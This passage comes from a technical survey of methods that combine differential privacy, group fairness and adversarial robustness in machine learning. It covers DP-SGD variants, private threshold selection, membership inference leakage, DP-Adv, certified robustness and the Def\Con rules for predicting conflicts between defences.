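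Lowy and colleagues proved that this procedure converges even when each step uses only a small batch, which no earlier private and fair method could guarantee. In their bound, the remaining squared gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{d\,\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon_{priv}\,n},$$

where *d* is the number of parameters, usually far larger than the number of groups and outcomes, and *n* is the number of people. Doubling the data halves the bound, while a model with 100 times as many parameters has a bound ten times as large. A small gradient shows that training has settled, but the resulting model may not be the best one possible.

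In tests with logistic regression and privacy budgets from 0.5 to 9, their method's parity gap was about 80% smaller on average than that of Tran and colleagues at the same accuracy. This reduction is relative, so the gap could have fallen from 10 points to 2 or from 1 point to 0.2. They also trained a network with 1.6 million parameters to predict age from faces, with five racial groups. Earlier methods mostly failed on this task, and the new one needed budgets between 10 and 100, which give very weak protection. Their experiments, like those of Tran and colleagues, protect only the sensitive attribute, although their theory also covers the rest of the record.

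### Training each group separately

Tran, Fioretto and colleagues (2023), in *FairDP*, protect the whole record and use no fairness penalty. Each step of their method works as follows:

1. Give every group a copy of the current model.
2. For each group, draw a batch from that group alone, clip the gradients, add noise and update the group's copy.
3. Average the copies, giving each group equal weight.

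Each person belongs to one group, so each record affects only one of the noisy updates. The privacy budget for a single group therefore also holds for the whole dataset. In the batch of ten borrowers above, group 0's average gradient is (0.6, −0.3) and group 1's clipped average is (0, 1). Updating the model with their equal-weight average, (0.30, 0.35), lowers the loss for both groups, whereas ordinary DP-SGD raised it for group 1.

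Equal weights also make the update noisier. With a noise level of 1, DP-SGD adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to each coordinate of the average. FairDP divides group 1's noise by only two people, which raises the standard deviation to 0.26. The FairDP paper acknowledges that the method needs enough data from every group.

On the Adult dataset, with a privacy budget of 0.5, FairDP reduced the demographic parity gap from 7.9 points in an ordinary model to 1.4, and accuracy was about 4% lower. With a budget of 2, which gives weaker privacy, the gap was 2.5 points. The FairDP paper concludes that privacy improves fairness in its method.

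That conclusion needs care, because noise and tight limits can produce parity by making the model uninformative. FairDP also limits the length of the weights in the model's last layer. Tightening this limit from 1.0 to 0.25 closed the parity gap completely, but accuracy fell from 80% to 75%, below the 76% achieved by predicting "low earner" for everyone. The chance of ranking a random high earner above a random low earner fell from 80% to 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

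FairDP's worst-case fairness certificate has the same weakness. It relies on the noise in the last layer to limit how far anyone's chance of approval can be from one half. If the norm of the weights can be as large as one standard deviation of the noise, the certificate allows a parity gap of 68 percentage points. To guarantee a gap below 8 points, the standard deviation would have to be about ten times the norm, which would make decisions nearly random. A tighter certificate uses the training data but assumes that future applicants resemble the people in it.

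### Randomising the record of each person's group

In all of these methods, the developer sees the true records. *Local* differential privacy removes the need to trust the developer, because each person adds noise to their own data before sharing it. With *randomised response* and a privacy budget of 1, a person reports their true group with probability 73% and the other group otherwise.

This makes the groups look more alike in the data. If 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 repay, and the groups are equally large, the difference between the reported groups falls from 20 points to 9.2. In *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025) derived the rule that reduces this difference the most at a given privacy level. For two groups, members of the larger group report a group at random, while members of the smaller group report their true group with probability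 $1-e^{-\varepsilon_{priv}}/2$. With a privacy budget of 1, this probability is 82%, and the difference in the example falls to 7.0 points.

The actual repayment rates haven't changed, so a smaller difference in the data helps only if the resulting model makes fairer decisions. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that its decisions are fairer when the models compared are equally accurate and each offers the best possible trade-off between accuracy and parity. The benefit probably comes from models that use the group as an input, because they learn to rely on it less when it is randomised. If a model doesn't use the group as an input and has no fairness constraint, randomising the group doesn't affect its decisions.

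In their experiments, the rule preserved accuracy but left substantial demographic parity gaps of 11.0 points on Adult and 24.3 on COMPAS with a privacy budget of 1. At the same accuracy, a non-private method that adjusts a finished model's predictions left gaps of 11.5 and 26.8 points. They contrast this result with private training by a central developer, which can harm fairness. But randomising one attribute leaves every other feature intact, whereas DP-SGD clips and adds noise to all the gradients that the model learns from.

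Randomised groups also make a fairness constraint harder to enforce. With five groups and a privacy budget of 1, people report their true group only 40% of the time. Tran and colleagues tested a fair training method on bank data with five age groups randomised in this way, and it reduced the parity gap only from 34.1 points to 33.6. Their own method, which had access to the true groups, reduced it to 19.3.

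### Choosing thresholds privately

A developer can avoid a private penalty by training a private model first and adjusting its decision thresholds afterwards. Xue and Yu use the most accurate rule that keeps the demographic parity gap within a limit α. Under this rule, a bank approves an applicant from group 1 if the estimated probability of repayment is at least $\tfrac12+\tau/(2\pi_1)$, and one from group 0 if it is at least $\tfrac12-\tau/(2\pi_0)$, where $\pi_a$ here is group $a$'s share of the population. The bank chooses the τ closest to zero that meets the limit. If group 1 makes up 10% of the population and τ is −0.02, the thresholds are 0.40 for group 1 and 0.51 for group 0.

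For a single bank, Xue and Yu measure the gap at every τ on data held back from training and add the same random amount to the whole curve. The bank then chooses the τ at which the shifted curve meets the limit. One person can change the gap only slightly, so the noise can be small. With a privacy budget of 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point if the smaller group has 1,000 people in the held-back data, and about 10 points if it has 100.

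The gap for future applicants exceeds α by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{N\varepsilon_{priv}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where *N* is the number of records. The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second is due to privacy. With 10,000 records and a budget of 1, the first is 0.01 and the second 0.0001, so privacy adds very little to the error in enforcing parity on a large dataset. The guarantee assumes that every group has a substantial share of the data. Like other methods with group-specific thresholds, this one also requires the bank to use each applicant's group when it decides.

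When several banks cooperate without pooling their records, each sends noisy counts to a central server. Xue and Yu arrange these counts in a tree, where each level splits the range of τ into intervals half as wide as those on the level above. With 1,024 candidate values of τ, one record affects a single count on each of ten levels, whereas counting applicants separately above each value would let it affect up to 1,024 counts. The server adds up the counts for a few intervals to estimate the gap at any τ. Their bound on the loss of accuracy has separate terms for the loss from making the classifier private and the loss from making the fairness threshold private.

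### Fairness constraints and membership leakage

A fairness constraint can itself put people's privacy at risk. Chang and Shokri studied this in 2021 using *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a person's record was in the training data. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh describe the risk as present even in models trained without differential privacy.

Small groups are the most exposed because a constraint gives each of their records more weight, as it did in the poisoning attacks. The model may therefore fit those people closely without getting better at judging others like them. Suppose a model is right about 80% of group 1's training records and 70% of new applicants from that group. An attacker is given an equal number of each and guesses that a person was in the training data if the model is right about them, and that they weren't if it is wrong. These guesses are correct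 55% of the time. If the constraint raises the model's accuracy on the training records to 95% but leaves its accuracy on new applicants at 70%, the guesses are correct 62.5% of the time.

Differential privacy for the whole record limits an attacker's ability to tell whether someone's record was in the training data, however the developer enforces fairness. If half the records the attacker tests were in that data, pure differential privacy with a budget of 1 holds the attacker to at most 73% correct guesses on average, but a budget of 8 raises that limit to 99.97%. Methods that protect only the sensitive attribute set no such limit, so they can keep a borrower's race or sex private while the model still reveals that the borrower was in the bank's records.

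## Combining differential privacy with adversarial training

Adversarial training can expose people in the training data to membership inference, as a fairness constraint can. The model learns to be robust around its training records, but this robustness carries over only partly to new inputs. Developers who use adversarial training on personal records therefore have an extra reason to use differential privacy.

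### What adversarial training reveals

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested networks trained with six defences against evasion. All six made it easier to tell training images from new ones. Their attack classifies an image as training data if the model's confidence in the correct class exceeds a threshold. A second version first perturbs the image with PGD. The table compares ordinary and PGD-based training, using whichever version of the attack worked better. Random guesses would be right half the time.

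| Dataset | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, new images | Correct guesses, ordinary training | Correct guesses, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 99.0% | 77.6% | 55.9% | 68.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.9% | 68.1% | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 46.6% | 57.4% | 75.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap in robust accuracy between training and test data accounts for nearly all of the membership leak. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever the adversarially trained model classified an example correctly under a PGD attack would be right about 75% of the time (50 + (96.1 − 46.6)/2).

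Some of this leakage is avoidable. A network trained with TRADES had almost the same robust accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images (46.5%), but the attacker guessed correctly only 67.1% of the time. The network's robust accuracy on training images was 76%, so it had overfitted less.

Adversarial training may also help an attacker reconstruct what the training data looked like. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) generated faces from face-recognition networks and used a separate classifier to check whether each face matched the intended person. For one adversarially trained network, an ordinary classifier recognised 43% of the faces, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90% of the same faces. With stronger attacks and the adversarially trained classifier, leakage closely followed robust accuracy across many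 kinds of training.

They did not test DP-SGD, and its usual guarantee may not prevent this attack. The guarantee limits the influence of a single record, but a face-recognition network learns each face from many photographs. With 50 photographs of someone and a privacy budget of 1 per photograph, the formal limit on that person's influence is a factor of $e^{50}$, which is too large to protect them in practice.

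### Why the privacy guarantee can survive

Bu, Li and Zhao proposed the most direct combination, DP-Adv, in 2021. Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, describe and test it. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. Replace each input $x_i$ with a perturbed input $x_i'$, found by running PGD against the current model.
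3. Compute each record's gradient at $x_i'$ and clip it to length *C*.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add noise and update the model, as in DP-SGD.

The attack in the second step uses only one person's record and the current parameters, so the gradient has the form

$$g_i=\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta_t,\,x_i'(\theta_t,x_i,y_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Other people can affect $g_i$ only through $\theta_t$, which the noise in earlier steps protects. Removing one person from the batch removes one term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged. That term has norm at most $C$, however strong the attack was, so the usual noise and privacy accounting still apply.

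The privacy accounting for DP-SGD allows each step to depend on the results of earlier ones. It also allows any method of computing a gradient, as long as the algorithm uses only one record and then clips the result. These rules cover both reasons Thakkar and colleagues give for doubting that the guarantee is complete, which are that a non-private optimiser creates the perturbed inputs and that the training set changes in every pass.

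The privacy guarantee fails if one person's perturbation or gradient depends on other people's records. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, causes this by rescaling internal values using their mean and spread in the batch. If four people have values of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the mean is 4. Without the fourth person it is 2, which changes the perturbations and gradients of the other three. Clipping each gradient doesn't limit this effect. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) describes freezing the normalisation at its pretraining values as a solution for pretrained networks. In its experiments with DP-SGD, freezing gave much better accuracy than the usual replacement, which normalises each input separately.

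A developer can also break the guarantee by adding several perturbed copies of a record to the batch as if each came from a different person. Suppose three copies have gradients of (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and *C* is 1. Clipping leaves each one unchanged, but their sum has length 2.8, so this person has nearly three times the permitted influence. Averaging the three gradients before clipping gives a length of 0.93, which is within the limit.

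### Why accuracy suffers

Perturbed inputs tend to have longer gradients because the attack increases the loss. The defaulter in the toy bank model has an income of 0.2 and a debt of 0.4. If a logistic function turns scores into probabilities, the model gives this person a 40% chance of repaying, and the gradient for the two weights is (0.08, 0.16), with a length of 0.18. PGD with a radius of 0.3 changes the income to 0.5 and the debt to 0.1. The predicted chance rises to 59%, and the gradient becomes (0.29, 0.06), with a length of 0.30.

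A clipping threshold of 0.2 would leave the original gradient intact but shrink the perturbed one by a third. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would avoid this but increase the noise by half.

*On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a related effect without adversarial training. When a pretrained network learned to classify scenes, small clipping thresholds removed the most signal from the hardest classes, and larger thresholds improved accuracy on those classes. Adversarial training makes the whole task harder, so the choice of threshold may matter more there.

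In *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022) analysed a simple problem with two linearly separable classes. They found that private optimisation adds a term that grows with the number of dimensions, which makes a robust model harder to learn. They also found that the perturbation radius and the clipping threshold increase the curvature of the loss, which implies worse performance on new data.

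Higher curvature also increases the harm from noise. Near a minimum with curvature *h*, adding random noise with standard deviation *s* to a parameter raises the loss by about $hs^2/2$ on average, so the same noise raises the loss four times as much when the curvature is four times as high.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) gives an upper bound on the loss under attack for networks trained with DP-SGD. The part of the bound due to privacy noise grows with the square root of the number of training steps. This suggests that noise harms robustness, but an upper bound doesn't prove that a private network must be less robust than an ordinary one.

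### Training small networks from scratch

Thakkar and colleagues used a small convolutional network to compare DP-Adv with each method alone. The privacy budget was 1 for the first two datasets and 3 for CIFAR-10. Where the table gives two figures, the first is ordinary accuracy and the second is robust accuracy.

| Dataset | DP-SGD, ordinary accuracy | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
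| MNIST | 94.7% | 99.1%, 94.6% | 94.7%, 73.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.9% | 85.7%, 76.7% | 72.5%, 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.6% | 66.0%, 33.7% | 43.1%, 24.4% |

The combination is not effective by Duddu and colleagues' standard, because robust accuracy is 9 to 30 percentage points lower than with adversarial training alone. The reasons differ between datasets. On MNIST, the attack overturned correct predictions for 22% of images, compared with 5% without privacy, so the private network was easier to fool. On CIFAR-10, adding privacy reduced this share from 32% to 19%, but robust accuracy was still lower because the private network made more mistakes even without an attack.

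Privacy held up better, with membership guesses against DP-Adv right about 50% of the time, as with DP-SGD alone. Thakkar and colleagues based these guesses on a simple confidence threshold, so a stronger attack might do better. The formal guarantee is much weaker than the measured result, since even pure differential privacy with a budget of 3 would allow up to 95% correct guesses.

Adversarial training without differential privacy leaked more than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 after 100 passes through the data, but less on Fashion-MNIST, where the network had not overfitted. This fits the results of Song and colleagues, where the network that overfitted less also leaked less.

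### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained network already has useful features, so it has less to learn during private training. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that starting from a pretrained network consistently brings private accuracy closer to non-private accuracy than training from scratch does.

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, tested whether this also helps adversarial training. They took a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training used a radius of 2/255. For the models trained without it, they chose the learning rate and clipping threshold for either robustness or accuracy.

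| Training | Privacy budget | No attack | Attack radius 2/255 | Attack radius 4/255 | Attack radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | None | 93.4% | 89.1% | 83.1% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial | 8 | 91.7% | 86.1% | 78.6% | 57.8% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 90.5% | 83.8% | 75.6% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary, chosen for robustness | None | 94.3% | 79.8% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| Ordinary, chosen for robustness | 2 | 89.7% | 81.1% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
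| Ordinary, chosen for accuracy | 2 | 92.9% | 33.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

With a privacy budget of 2, private adversarial training lost 3 points of ordinary accuracy and 5 points of robust accuracy at the training radius. The loss of robust accuracy grew to 13 points at a radius of 8/255. When training and testing instead used attacks that limit the total length of the perturbation, the private and non-private models had almost the same robust accuracy at a length of 0.5 (70.5% and 71.2%). The combination is therefore nearly effective in this setting, at least for small perturbations.

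The last two rows have the same privacy budget but very different robustness. Neither the learning rate nor the clipping threshold affects the budget for a single run, so a developer can choose them for robustness. But comparing many settings on private data uses more of the budget, because the choice reveals something about the data. Poor settings may explain some earlier reports that DP-SGD makes models easier to fool.

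Private training improved robustness even without adversarial training, from 53.6% to 68.9% at a radius of 4/255. Bu and Zhang explain this with the two-class model that Xu and colleagues used to study how adversarial training affects different classes. In this model, members of the spread-out class tend to have longer gradients, which pull the decision boundary towards its natural position. A very small clipping threshold makes all gradients about equally long, so the boundary can settle closer to the robust position. Bu and Zhang show that private training can stop there, but not that it must, and their argument covers only a linear model that learns just the position of the boundary.

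A stronger, self-tuning form of PGD gave almost the same results on these models, which had no adversarial training. This is some evidence against gradient masking, and an attack that uses no gradients would be a further check.

The results depend on keeping the pretrained features fixed. When Bu and Zhang trained every layer of a standard network to detect smiles in celebrity photographs, without adversarial training, robust accuracy at 2/255 was about 1% with or without privacy. They had not tuned these networks for robustness, so private adversarial training of a whole pretrained network might still work.

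### Noise on inputs and noise on gradients

Differential privacy can also be used to certify predictions, but the guarantee then covers the pixels or other features of an input rather than the training records. Lecuyer and colleagues' *PixelDP* treats an image as a dataset and its pixels as the records. It adds noise to the input or to an internal layer, which limits how much a small change to the pixels can alter the average score of each class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the general argument that a prediction is robust if the class scores are differentially private and the margin between them is large enough.

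Suppose a perturbation can change any average score by at most a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, ignoring δ. If the two classes have scores of 0.75 and 0.25, an attacker can at most lower the first to 0.45 and raise the second to 0.41. The first class still scores higher, so the prediction is certified. With scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the attacker could reverse the order in the worst case, so the method gives no certificate.

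PixelDP uses noise to limit how much a few pixels can affect a prediction, which gives no privacy to the people in the training data. DP-SGD protects them by using noise to limit how much one person's record can affect the model. A system that needs both robustness and privacy has to establish each guarantee separately.

*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2019) presents StoBatch, which combines differential privacy with adversarial training by adding noise to inputs and hidden layers. StoBatch adds noise to the training images, then creates adversarial examples from the noisy images. It also adds noise to the training objective of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the images. At prediction time, it combines the protection from noise in different layers into one robustness certificate.

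The noise can be large because its scale is proportional to

$$\frac{d(\beta+2)}{m\,\varepsilon_{priv}},$$

where *d* is the number of input values, β is the number of hidden units, *m* is the batch size and $\varepsilon_{priv}$ is the budget for this part of the training. With 784 pixels, 30 hidden units, a batch of 2,500 and a budget of 1, the scale is about 10, although pixel values range only from −1 to 1. Thakkar and colleagues say that StoBatch's protection comes at the cost of accuracy and robustness.

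### Smoothing a private model

*Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) provides both guarantees more simply. It trains a network with DP-SGD and then applies randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Smoothing uses only the finished model, not the training records, so it causes no further privacy loss.

If the noise has standard deviation *s*, and the two most common answers have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the prediction cannot change within a radius of

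$$r=\frac{s}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The radius limits the total length of a perturbation, not the change to each pixel. The method estimates the probabilities from 10,000 noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

This works only if the network classifies noisy inputs well, so Wu and colleagues also train it on noisy copies of each record. Their method, DP-CERT, averages the gradients of a record and its copies before clipping, so the privacy guarantee is the same as for DP-SGD. The copies can have random noise or adversarial perturbations.

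The table gives ordinary accuracy and then the share of test images that the model classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25. The private models have a privacy budget of 3, and *s* is 0.25.

| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.3%, 55.5% | 94.8%, 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 85.9%, 53.2% | 89.7%, 3.3% |
| DP-SGD with noisy copies | 84.8%, 75.8% | 87.6%, 41.8% |
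| DP-SGD with adversarial copies | 84.0%, 75.9% | 87.9%, 44.3% |

Training on copies greatly increased certified accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points or less. Adversarial copies were hardly better than random noise, and often worse at higher noise levels. Since they also require extra computation, Wu and colleagues advise against using them in private training. One or two copies were enough, which also limits the computation needed for DP-SGD. Cresswell warns that this computation can rise steeply with the number of copies.

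The comparison shows that certified robustness can still improve greatly under DP-SGD. It does not show how much of the usual protection is lost by training privately, because it does not include a non-private network trained on noisy copies. The certificates also cover only small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.25 spread evenly over a Fashion-MNIST image allows each pixel to change by about 2 of its 255 steps.

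On CIFAR-10, DP-CERT certified more images than StoBatch and two other earlier methods at the same privacy budget. The figures for the earlier methods come from another paper, which used a larger pretrained network, so the methods differed in more than their training.

Wu and colleagues also examined why DP-SGD alone gives weak certificates. On MNIST, it left some test images with very large input gradients, so a small change to the image could greatly change the loss. They attributed this to clipping, which reduces the influence of hard examples, so the network never learns to classify them securely. Training on noisy copies reduced the number of such images.

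## Using all three together: prediction rules and tests

A bank that wants a fair, robust and private model would need at least one training run, and usually many, to test each promising combination of methods. Duddu and colleagues developed Def\Con, a set of rules for predicting, before any training, whether two or more defences will work together. The rules apply only to defences used exactly as published, so they don't cover methods that rewrite the training objective to serve two aims, such as adversarial training with a parity budget.

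### Predicting conflicts without training

Def\Con takes two defences in the order in which the developer applies them. Each belongs to one of three stages. It changes the data before training, the training procedure, or the finished model and its outputs. The rules are:

1. If both defences belong to the same stage, go to step 2. Otherwise, go to step 3.
2. If the second defence changes the whole model or all of the data, predict a conflict, because it will probably overwrite the first. If it changes only some records or predictions, or nothing, predict that the combination works.
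3. If the first defence doesn't rely on a weakness that attackers also use, predict that the combination works. Otherwise, go to step 4.
4. If the second defence removes that weakness, predict a conflict. If not, predict that the combination works.

Watermarks show why the last two steps are needed. If a developer watermarks a model with a backdoor, such as a white square that the model links to a chosen label, a later defence that removes backdoors also removes the watermark.

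Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a simpler rule, which predicts that two defences work together only if they belong to different stages. They used eight combinations with known results and 30 new ones, which they tested on pictures of clothing and faces. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of working combinations and the share of conflicting combinations that a rule identifies correctly.

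| Rule | Eight known combinations | 30 new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Def\Con | 90% | 86% |
| One defence per stage | 40% | 36% |

The simpler rule did worse than always giving the same answer, which scores 50%. It missed every conflict because the defences in each combination that failed belonged to different stages.

The result for the known combinations is weaker evidence for Def\Con, because Duddu and colleagues used earlier research to refine the rules. One correct prediction is also doubtful, because it assumes that fairness and privacy methods that both act on the data before training change only some records. Elsewhere, the same paper gives fair or private data generation as an example of a change to all the data. If these methods were classified that way, Def\Con would have wrongly predicted a conflict, and its balanced accuracy would be 80%.

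Predictions for the new combinations had a balanced accuracy of 81% before better settings made one of the failed combinations work. Two predictions were still wrong, both involving methods discussed here. In one case, a fairness penalty stopped a test of model ownership from working, and in the other, pruning a network after adversarial training destroyed its robustness.

### Applying the rules to the three methods

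Adversarial training, DP-SGD and a fairness penalty all change the whole model during training. Step 2 therefore predicts a conflict for every pair, in either order. Duddu and colleagues didn't test these predictions. They left out all ten pairs in which both defences act during training, because combining them would require changing the methods or using an unusual schedule, such as alternating between the two.

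The prediction assumes that the second method makes the model forget what it learned from the first. That can happen when a developer applies them one after the other, but joint training optimises for both aims at every step. In the experiments with a parity budget, for example, the model kept most of the protection it gained from adversarial training.

Differential privacy gives a firmer reason not to train in sequence, because every step that uses private records has to be differentially private. If a bank uses DP-SGD and then runs ordinary adversarial training on the same records, the second phase has no clipping or noise, so the final model has no privacy guarantee. Reversing the order doesn't help, because DP-SGD would start from a model that already depends on those records.

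To match the single-method results for judging age from UTKFace photographs, a combination of all three methods would need a robust accuracy of about 37% and an equalised-odds gap of about 11 points with a privacy budget of 2.89. To be viable, the combination should also have an accuracy not far below 73%.

These targets are uncertain. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 1.3 points for robust accuracy and 2.8 points for the gap. Duddu and colleagues ran two other experiments with the same adversarial training, followed by steps that left the network unchanged. Average robust accuracy differed between them, at 39.3% and 42.0%. In three similar experiments with the fairness penalty, the average gap ranged from 7.5 to 12.6 points. A combination that misses a target by two or three points may therefore be no worse than the single method.

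### Setting group thresholds afterwards

The predictions are more favourable if the bank leaves fairness until after training and sets a separate decision threshold for each group. Thresholds and adversarial training belong to different stages, so Def\Con goes to step 3, where it predicts that the combination works because adversarial training doesn't rely on a weakness. The same reasoning applies to thresholds set after DP-SGD.

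Duddu and colleagues couldn't test either prediction, because the threshold method they tried didn't work on their images. They expect it to behave like pruning, since both make sweeping changes after training. If so, it would harm robustness. When they pruned adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy fell from 76.6% to 46.0% on clothing and from 37.4% to zero on faces.

Changing thresholds is unlikely to do this much damage, because it doesn't change the network's scores. An attack that could move an applicant's probability by at most 5 points still can't move it further. But a new threshold can have more applicants within 5 points of it. Suppose four applicants in group 1 have probabilities between 45% and 55%, and 15 have probabilities between 35% and 45%. Lowering the group's threshold from 50% to 40% raises the number of decisions an attacker could reverse from four to 15.

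Chai and Wang's experiments offer some direct support for this order. They tested three forms of fair adversarial training, one of which adjusted thresholds, and all three kept the demographic parity gap on Adult below 10 points under a parity attack. Thresholds also give applicants a new way to cheat if they declare their own group. Someone in group 0 with a probability of 45% could get a loan by claiming to be in group 1.

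After DP-SGD, setting thresholds leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged only if the bank doesn't use private records again to choose them. Duddu and colleagues describe any defence applied after private training as "free", but fitting thresholds normally requires data on people's groups and often their outcomes. Suppose the bank sets group 1's threshold at the score that approves 80% of that group's reliable borrowers. The threshold could then equal one borrower's score, and someone who knew that borrower's details could use the model to confirm that the bank had used the borrower's record.

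The bank can add noise when it chooses the thresholds, but this uses part of the privacy budget. If training has a budget of 2.89 and choosing thresholds on the same records has a budget of 1, the total is at most 3.89. If the bank sets aside different people's records for the thresholds, each person's data enters only one step, and the overall budget stays at 2.89. Xue and Yu choose their private thresholds using records held back in this way. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) considers demographic parity and differential privacy together for models with more than two possible outputs.

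A bank could also combine all three aims by using private adversarial training and then choosing thresholds privately on held-back records. Def\Con's rules don't cover this option, because private adversarial training modifies both adversarial training and DP-SGD. If applied anyway, the rules would reject the combination, because they check methods in pairs and treat adversarial training and DP-SGD as conflicting.

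### Why three methods can fail when pairs work

Checking the methods in pairs can also make the combination of all three look better than it is. Suppose a typical borrower's gradient has length 1, adversarial training doubles it, and a fairness method doubles it again for group 1. The clipping threshold is 2.

| Training | Gradient length, group 0 | Gradient length, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and privacy | 1 | 2 |
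| Robustness and privacy | 2 | 2 |
| Fairness and robustness | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 2 | 4, clipped to 2 |

Clipping has no effect when private training is combined with only one of the other two methods, but when all three are combined, it removes all of group 1's extra weight. Duddu and colleagues successfully trained several combinations of three defences, but none included more than one of the methods considered here.

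In *SoK*, their separate survey of side effects, Duddu and colleagues conjecture that these interactions arise because defences change how much a model overfits or memorises its training data, which affects other risks. They measure memorisation of a record by how much training on it raises the model's chance of predicting its label correctly. If a model is right about a borrower 90% of the time when trained with the borrower's record and 40% of the time when trained without it, memorisation of that record is 0.5.

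Differential privacy directly limits how much one record can affect the model. With pure differential privacy and a budget of 0.1, an outcome that has a 40% chance without the record can have at most a 44% chance with it. By contrast, Cresswell explains that fairness training can make a model memorise underrepresented people more strongly, and that adversarial training can increase the influence of individual records. The model may therefore need to learn a lot from a few people in a small group, which a strict privacy budget prevents. The conjecture helps identify possible conflicts but doesn't predict their size.

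*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* explains more precisely how privacy noise can harm both fairness and robustness. Its upper bound on a group's loss includes a privacy term, which is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data and to the ratio of the strength of its typical features to the noise in training. If one of two groups makes up 10% of the data and has features half as strong as the other's, its privacy term is 9 × 2 = 18 times as large, ignoring clipping.

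The same noise makes the network learn random features unrelated to the classes, which an attacker can exploit. Pretraining on public data can help, but it helps less when the public data differs from the private data. These results are bounds for a small network and simplified data, so losses in practice may follow a different pattern.

### Experiments with all three aims

Rizk (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Framework for Machine Learning Trustworthiness*, a master's thesis at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, trained networks for robustness, fairness and differential privacy together. The data was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The network predicted the digit, and colour served as the protected attribute. In outline, the basic objective was

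$$L(\theta)+\beta\,D_{KL}\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)+\lambda\,G(\theta).$$

The second term measures how far a PGD attack moves the predictions, as in TRADES. The third, *G*, is the demographic parity gap, measured as the largest difference between red and green images in how often the network predicts any one digit. The algorithm minimises this objective with DP-SGD. Rizk measured the gap on 512 images treated as public, so that term used none of the privacy budget. The reported privacy budget was 2 after 20 passes through the data.

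Rizk also tried methods from *multi-objective optimisation*, which look for a range of good compromises instead of one best model. The goal is to approximate the *Pareto front*, the set of models that can't be improved on one aim without getting worse on another. The table gives each method's best value on each measure.

| How the method sets the weights | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Parity gap |
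|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties β and λ | 89.5% | 55.1% | 16.7 points |
| Ten sets of weights that sum to one | 92.8% | 61.4% | 8.8 points |
| Pareto MTL, which adjusts them during training | 86.5% | 56.5% | 9.1 points |
| EPO, which also adjusts them during training | 91.8% | 59.0% | 16.1 points |
| COSMOS, which trains one model for many weightings | 89.3% | 57.1% | 9.2 points |

The values in a row can come from different models, as Rizk warns. For instance, an early model that had barely learned to distinguish digits could have a small parity gap.

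Another result suggests that the aims conflicted very little. Rizk measured the volume of possible losses that at least one model improves on, with the ordinary loss, the loss under attack and the parity gap each capped at 3. For the second method in the table, a single model with the best value of all three would give a volume of (3 − 1.546)(3 − 1.708)(3 − 0.088) = 5.47, which matches the reported volume. Either one model came close to the best result on every aim, or the calculation used the best value of each measure instead of the individual models' results.

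Rizk nevertheless concludes that accuracy, robustness, fairness and privacy conflict. Accuracy and robustness improved with more training, but this also used more of the privacy budget. Adding the fairness term slightly reduced robustness, raising the smallest shift in predictions under attack from about 0.020 to 0.025.

The experiment has no single-method baselines, so it doesn't show whether the combination is effective. An accuracy of 61% under PGD might be close to what adversarial training achieves alone on these images, or far below it. Colour is also an easy protected attribute to handle, because a model can identify digits accurately without using it. In lending, the groups may differ in how often they repay, so enforcing parity is likely to reduce accuracy more.

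The comparison between methods also has problems. The fixed penalties each ranged from 0.5 to 5, against a weight of 1 for accuracy, so accuracy got between one eleventh and half of the total weight. Weights that sum to one can favour accuracy much more strongly, so the better results may come from a wider search. EPO also computes separate noisy gradients for accuracy and robustness from the same images, which at the same noise level probably takes its true privacy budget above 2.

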